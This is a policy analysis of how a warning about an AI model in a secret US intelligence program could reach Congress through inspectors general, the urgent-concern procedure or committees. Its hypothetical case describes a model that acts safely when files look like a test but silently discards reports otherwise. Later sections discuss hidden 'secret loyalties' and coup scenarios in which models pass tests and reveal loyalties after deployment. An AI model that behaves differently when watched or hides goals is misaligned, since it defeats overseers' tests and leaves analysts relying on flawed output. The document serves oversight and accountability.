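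Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also introduced nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still discussing additions to that bill at the end of November. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections in the next Congress. The whistleblower bill has supporters in both parties, so the Democratic victory in the midterms may matter less to it than to more partisan AI proposals.

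The Senate's health, education and labor committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That fits a bill about private employment, but the intelligence committees would be better placed to notice that it contains nothing about classified information.

Supporters of the bill argue that employees often learn about a danger before anyone else and that current law protects too few of them. Bullock and Arnold note that the main existing protection for workers at the leading AI companies, California's general whistleblower statute, covers only reports of broken laws. California's newer AI safety law does protect some reports of danger, but only at a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Supporters also say the bill would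 cost companies little, because it only bars them from punishing whistleblowers and does not require them to run tests or delay a product.

Public opposition was slight when Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, but they take seriously the objection that a broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The bill answers most of this objection by protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company, not to the press or watchdog groups. Companies could also reasonably object that "appropriately respond" is vague, and that a jury might decide years later whether a company had handled a disputed technical risk correctly. But the jury would have to decide only whether the worker's belief was reasonable and whether the company punished her for reporting it, not whether the model was safe.

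Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but say that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI workers quiet.

Congress could also make more AI concerns reportable by giving developers new legal duties. A company that keeps a dangerous model out of the government's testing program currently breaks no rule, because the June order makes participation voluntary. According to the news outlet MeriTalk, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models, and to information about their safety tests, before release. Under such a law, an employee who knew a company had hidden a model from the NSA could report a violation without having to prove the model was dangerous.

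## One AI warning followed through each route

If every official met the legal deadlines, a warning about an AI model in a secret intelligence program could reach Congress in 21 to 28 days. The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took 257 days to reach Congress. A technical warning could meet the deadlines or take months, depending on whether an inspector general could obtain and understand the test records within two weeks, and on whether the warning accused the officials who had to pass it on.

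In this hypothetical case, a civilian at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tests a model that will sort reports on foreign missile forces and alert analysts to possible launches. The model belongs to a special access program, and the agency plans to field it in 45 days. The model sends nearly every uncertain report to an analyst when the files look like a test, but when she removes the signs of a test, it discards 18 of 200 uncertain reports without alerting anyone. A draft of the program's report to Congress includes her finding. The final version, which goes to the intelligence and armed services committees, describes the testing but omits the finding.

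It is unclear whether anyone has made a complaint like this. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community described six of the seven urgent-concern complaints it received between October 2025 and March 2026, and none of the six descriptions mentions an AI system. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because the seventh complaint was still open, other IGs also receive complaints, and a complaint about a special access program might stay entirely secret. Michael Atkinson, the former ICIG, later suggested in The Information that the world's most prominent AI whistleblower might be Frances Haugen, who had worked for Facebook rather than an intelligence agency.

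### What the evaluator would have to show

Her complaint has two parts, the model's behavior and the missing finding. The second is easier for an investigator to check, but the urgent-concern law covers withholding a material fact from Congress only if it is "willful", whereas it covers any false statement to Congress about one. If the report had claimed that the model behaved the same in all conditions, she would need only her results. Because the report leaves the results out, she also needs some evidence that somebody meant to keep them from Congress.

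The program office might have an innocent explanation. Another team may have failed to reproduce her result, or an editor may have cut several pages of technical detail. The ICIG's office, in rejecting one complaint, objected that the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the officials' intentions and was mostly speculating about their motives. The evaluator's complaint would be stronger if she could identify the draft that contained her finding, the person who removed it and any message that explained why.

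She should also describe the model's behavior cautiously. She knows that it acted differently after she changed the files, but she doesn't know whether it recognized a test. Some other feature of the files might have caused the change. The cause matters less for the complaint than the result, since analysts would miss the discarded reports either way.

### The DIA's inspector general

The simplest route is to ask the DIA's own IG to investigate. She should not describe the program in her first message, because she can't know whether the person who opens it is on the program's access list. She can say she has a complaint about a restricted program and ask for an investigator who has access or can get it.

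Even that message might not stay private. In 2014, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) notified Congress that the CIA had accessed communications related to whistleblowers during routine counterintelligence monitoring. The ICIG says it delivered declassified versions of the notices to Congress in November 2018. An evaluator worried about monitoring could make the first contact in person.

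The IG has a legal right to see the agency's records, but the program's managers keep the access list and could be slow to add an investigator. The Secretary of Defense or the DNI can also stop the investigation on national security grounds.

No deadline applies to an ordinary investigation, and the IG can only recommend a remedy. The agency could therefore field the model on day 45 while investigators were still interviewing the testers. An IG who was convinced sooner could use an older power to report a particularly serious problem to the agency head, who would have seven days to send the report to Congress. The IG, not the evaluator, would decide whether to use that power.

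### The urgent-concern procedure

The evaluator can start the urgent-concern procedure by confirming that she intends to report to Congress. If she files with the DIA's IG, her complaint should go through the Pentagon's IG and the Secretary of Defense and reach the intelligence committees within 28 days. Filing directly with the Pentagon's IG or the ICIG would save a week.

Congress would then have 17 to 24 days to act before the agency fielded the model. The committees could question officials, demand the test logs and threaten the program's budget. They could not simply order the agency to wait, and no deadline would require them to read the complaint before day 45.

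In fourteen days, the IG can compare the draft report with the final one and interview the person who edited it, but an office without AI specialists probably could not repeat the tests. It does not have to, because the law requires only that the complaint appear credible. But an IG who could not understand the logs might decline to make a finding, as the acting ICIG did at first in the Gabbard case. The evaluator could then be waiting for security guidance that has no deadline.

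The Pentagon's IG may find it easier than the ICIG to get the evidence. By law, the ICIG has direct access to information at every intelligence agency, however secret, but its office reports that it has no technical access of its own to most records outside ODNI. It often has to request them from offices whose leaders may be under investigation, which it warns creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". In this case, it might have to request the logs from the program office that removed the finding.

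More than one IG might also have authority over the case. The law requires them to decide quickly which office will investigate. If they cannot, the question goes to the DNI and the head of the department, who may be the same officials who would receive the complaint.

### Going to a committee directly

The evaluator could instead take the matter to a member of an intelligence committee. This could be the fastest route, since a committee that wanted to hear her could meet her within days. But no one in Congress would have to respond, and because her report is classified, the agency could argue that sharing it without approved security arrangements was unlawful. Her right to approach the committees would be clearer if she had first filed an urgent-concern complaint and the IG had not found it credible, provided she followed the security directions.

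The armed services committees might know more about the program. Section 119 of title 10 requires the Secretary of Defense to report on the Pentagon's special access programs to the committees that oversee and fund defense. For the most sensitive programs, the Secretary can give some details only to the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee. But section 3234 does not list these committees as recipients, so she has less protection for telling the people in Congress who may know the program best.

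| Route | Who has to act | Time limit | Who can stop or delay it | Who can read the test logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA's IG, ordinary investigation | The IG, then the agency head | None | The Secretary of Defense or the DNI; managers who control program access | Investigators with access to the program |
| Urgent concern through the Pentagon's IG | The IG, then the Secretary of Defense | 21 days, or 28 if the DIA's IG receives it first | The IG, by finding it not urgent; the Secretary, by not forwarding it; the White House, by claiming privilege | Investigators with access, then committee members and staff with access |
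| Urgent concern through the ICIG | The ICIG, then the DNI | 21 days | The ICIG, by finding it not urgent; the DNI, by not forwarding it; the White House, by claiming privilege | The ICIG by right, but the DIA may have to supply the logs |
| Direct contact with an intelligence committee | Nobody | None | The agency, by withholding security directions; the committee, by not responding | Members and staff with access |

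At any stage, her managers could take her off the program's access list, which would stop her from consulting the logs or rerunning the test. In the UFO complainant's case, the Pentagon's IG did not treat a similar loss of access as a clearance reprisal.

### If the evaluator works for a contractor

Suppose she works for the company that built the model. If the company has a contract with the DIA, she can use the same urgent-concern procedure. If it supplies the model under an Air Force contract unrelated to intelligence, she may not qualify, like the complainant in the recent case about a defense contractor's sales to foreign militaries. She could still go to the Pentagon's IG, but the deadlines for reaching Congress would not apply. She should therefore find out which agency holds the contract before filing.

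A contractor's employee would also have different evidence. She might know how the company trained the model, which the DIA may not know, but see little of what happens once the agency fields it. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data from the use of their models. An investigator might need testimony from both the company and the agency to find out why the model discards reports.

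### How quickly the models change

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks models by an index that combines more than 50 tests. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the ranking in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A complaint that took 21 days to reach Congress would arrive in less than half that time, and one that took 28 days would arrive in a little over half.

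The Gabbard complaint was pending for more than five such periods, from May 21, 2025, to February 2, 2026. In that time, at least five new models took the lead in Epoch's scores: o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Two more models passed GPT-5.2 Pro on February 5. The auditors in the Trailblazer case worked for about 14 months, long enough for eight or nine changes of leader at the same median.

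This comparison exaggerates how fast a model on a secret network would change. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and an agency does not replace its software whenever a competitor releases a higher-scoring model. The DIA might use the same version for a year. With a 257-day delay, analysts would then have relied on the faulty model for 212 days before Congress heard about it.

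If the agency updated the model, it could tell the committees that the evaluator had tested an old version. She might reply that the new version probably has the same fault, but someone would have to test it to find out, and by then she might have lost access. Her complaint about the missing finding would remain valid, because the agency would still have sent Congress an incomplete report, even if it had since stopped using the model.

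### Whether inspectors general could judge the evidence

The ICIG's office gives details of its staffing only in the classified versions of its reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its people could examine an AI model. Its published work on AI has mostly concerned ODNI's adoption of the technology. In the intelligence act for fiscal 2023, Congress told the office to examine how ODNI was developing and acquiring AI, what was preventing faster adoption, how the DNI was coordinating AI work across the agencies and whether ODNI was carrying out the act's AI provisions. According to the office, it finished this audit in December 2024. It found some barriers to faster adoption but made no recommendations, because ODNI was making progress.

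Other inspectors general published related audits. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that the department was mainly responsible for two of the act's 13 requirements. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (April 2025) reported that the department's intelligence office had no AI and faced barriers to adopting it faster.

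Two reviews were closer to the evaluator's concerns. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the Pentagon's central AI office was behind on some of its work. The evaluation is part of a series on the department's use of AI, so the Pentagon's inspector general has at least some experience with the subject. The Justice Department's inspector general audited AI at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration and found both benefits for intelligence work and risks to privacy and civil rights, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*.

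Investigators who audit why an agency is slow to adopt AI get little practice in deciding whether a model is hiding something, but they may learn which offices use AI and who keeps the records. The ICIG's office says its discussions with Congress about the ODNI audit led to several AI provisions in the intelligence act for fiscal 2026.

The ICIG's office also has limited time for discretionary work. Between October 2024 and March 2025, it delayed or deferred all such work because it had fallen behind on reviews that Congress had ordered. Christopher Fox has since reorganized the office, partly to make room for more discretionary projects. By March 2026, it had 12 audits and inspections under way. None of their descriptions mentions AI, although one is an inspection of an unnamed sensitive program.

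Atkinson had warned about this problem in April 2019, four months before he received the Ukraine complaint. In his report to Congress for the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, he wrote that the government planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security but showed little sign of making oversight a high priority. He added that inspectors general might lack the people and tools to find weaknesses in AI systems or judge whether agencies were using them legally. He called the likely result an "accountability deficit". *Where is the investment in AI oversight* (Strout, 2019) reported that Atkinson's office had brought in AI experts to speak to other agencies' inspectors general.

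Atkinson relied on public strategy documents, and he acknowledged that some of their goals might include oversight without using the word. He did not compare spending on AI with spending on its oversight. His office planned to evaluate how much IGs were investing in staff, training and technology to oversee AI, but he lost his post the following year. In his later article for The Information, he described his 2019 warning as an urgent concern, though he had made it in a routine report and not through the complaint procedure.

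Congress has a similar problem. Forethought argues that legislatures often lack access to secret AI projects and the capacity to assess them. It suggests bringing technical experts into Congress through fellowships and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise members on science and technology. Without such experts, a committee member who received the evaluator's logs might have to ask the DIA to explain them.

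The skills an IG would need depend on what the IG is trying to establish. A lawyer could find out who removed a paragraph from a report, but finding out why a model behaves differently when it is being tested is much harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors who could examine the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An IG's office could borrow specialists, as the Trailblazer auditors did, but it would also need the model's developer to let them see the training data.

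### When the warning concerns the people in charge

Suppose the evaluator notices that 15 of the 18 discarded reports contradicted what the Secretary of Defense had told Congress about the foreign missile force. This might be an accident of training, since the model could have learned from old reports that mostly agreed with the official view. But someone might also have trained it to protect the Secretary.

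The Foundation for American Innovation calls this kind of hidden training a secret loyalty. It argues that the executive branch has good reasons to look for models that favor their developer or a foreign government, but little reason to look for models that favor its own leaders. The agencies that could test government models for such loyalties all belong to the executive branch. That branch also awards large contracts to AI companies, licenses exports of the chips they depend on and enforces antitrust law against them. A company might therefore adjust a model to please officials without being asked.

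The commentary gives no example of an administration that has done this to an AI model. Its main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two lower courts thought the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The argument about incentives is still relevant to the evaluator, because a complaint under the urgent-concern procedure also must pass through the executive branch before reaching Congress.

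She could try to choose a route that avoids the accused official. A complaint about the Secretary of Defense could go through the ICIG and the DNI, and one about the DNI could go through the Pentagon's IG and the Secretary. Someone else would then be responsible for forwarding the complaint, but this would not guarantee access to the evidence. It would also help less if the model favored the President, who can dismiss both the Secretary and the DNI and whose lawyers can claim executive privilege.

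The foundation proposes that Congress let GAO, or a new body outside the executive's control, test the models that government uses. If GAO found the same behavior, Congress would not have to rely on one employee's complaint. But the reprisal statute for intelligence staff does not list GAO as a recipient of disclosures, so Congress would have to add it before the evaluator could safely report to GAO herself. GAO's testers would also need access to the special access program, which the Pentagon might resist.

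Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) considers a more extreme danger, that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Its main concern is heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It warns that their systems might pass security tests and reveal a hidden loyalty only after deployment, especially if the developers were technically far ahead of their overseers. These scenarios require AI much more capable than the systems that existed when the report came out.

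Forethought's concern about staffing is more immediate. Agencies now depend on people who might refuse an unlawful order or report it. If AI takes over their work, fewer employees will be able to notice wrongdoing. In the hypothetical case, Congress could learn about the missing finding only because a human had run the test and read the report, and an agency that automated its testing might have no such witness.

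Forethought therefore suggests keeping complete logs of how the government uses AI and automatically reporting signs of suspicious behavior to oversight bodies such as congressional committees. Atkinson had written that humans should keep the ability to speak up about AI's harms "until we train AI to blow the whistle on itself". Automatic reports would not depend on an employee's courage, but officials running the system could set it to ignore certain problems, and it might send committees thousands of false alarms. Forethought also wants Congress to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to speak to members.

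### The argument for keeping the present routes

An enemy would want the evaluator's finding, because anyone who knew which reports the model discarded could disguise launch preparations to resemble them. Each additional reader makes a leak a little more likely, and a leak could force the agency to abandon a useful system. In its 2019 report, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community argued that formal procedures protect both the secrets and the whistleblower, while unauthorized disclosures endanger intelligence sources and methods.

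The agency's leaders also have reason to fix the model, since they don't want to miss a missile launch. They may know about risks that the evaluator does not. Delaying the model could leave analysts with an older system that misses even more. Forethought accepts that some safeguards would slow the government's use of AI and considers this a serious drawback when foreign rivals are adopting AI too.

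Defenders of the present system can also point out that the Gabbard complaint was exceptional because it involved unusually sensitive intelligence. A complaint that took 21 days would reach Congress well before day 45, and the few members who received it could raise it privately with the agency.

These are good reasons to limit who sees the evidence, but they do not justify delaying it for people who have access. A deadline for security guidance, for example, would not add anyone to the program's access list. The argument that the agency will fix its own mistakes is also weaker here, because someone there had her finding and left it out of the report to Congress.

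The ICIG's office sent four complaints to the DNI and both intelligence committees between October 2018 and March 2019, but between October 2025 and March 2026 it received seven and sent none. The earlier complaints may have been stronger, or the office may have become stricter, but its published accounts contain too little detail to tell which.
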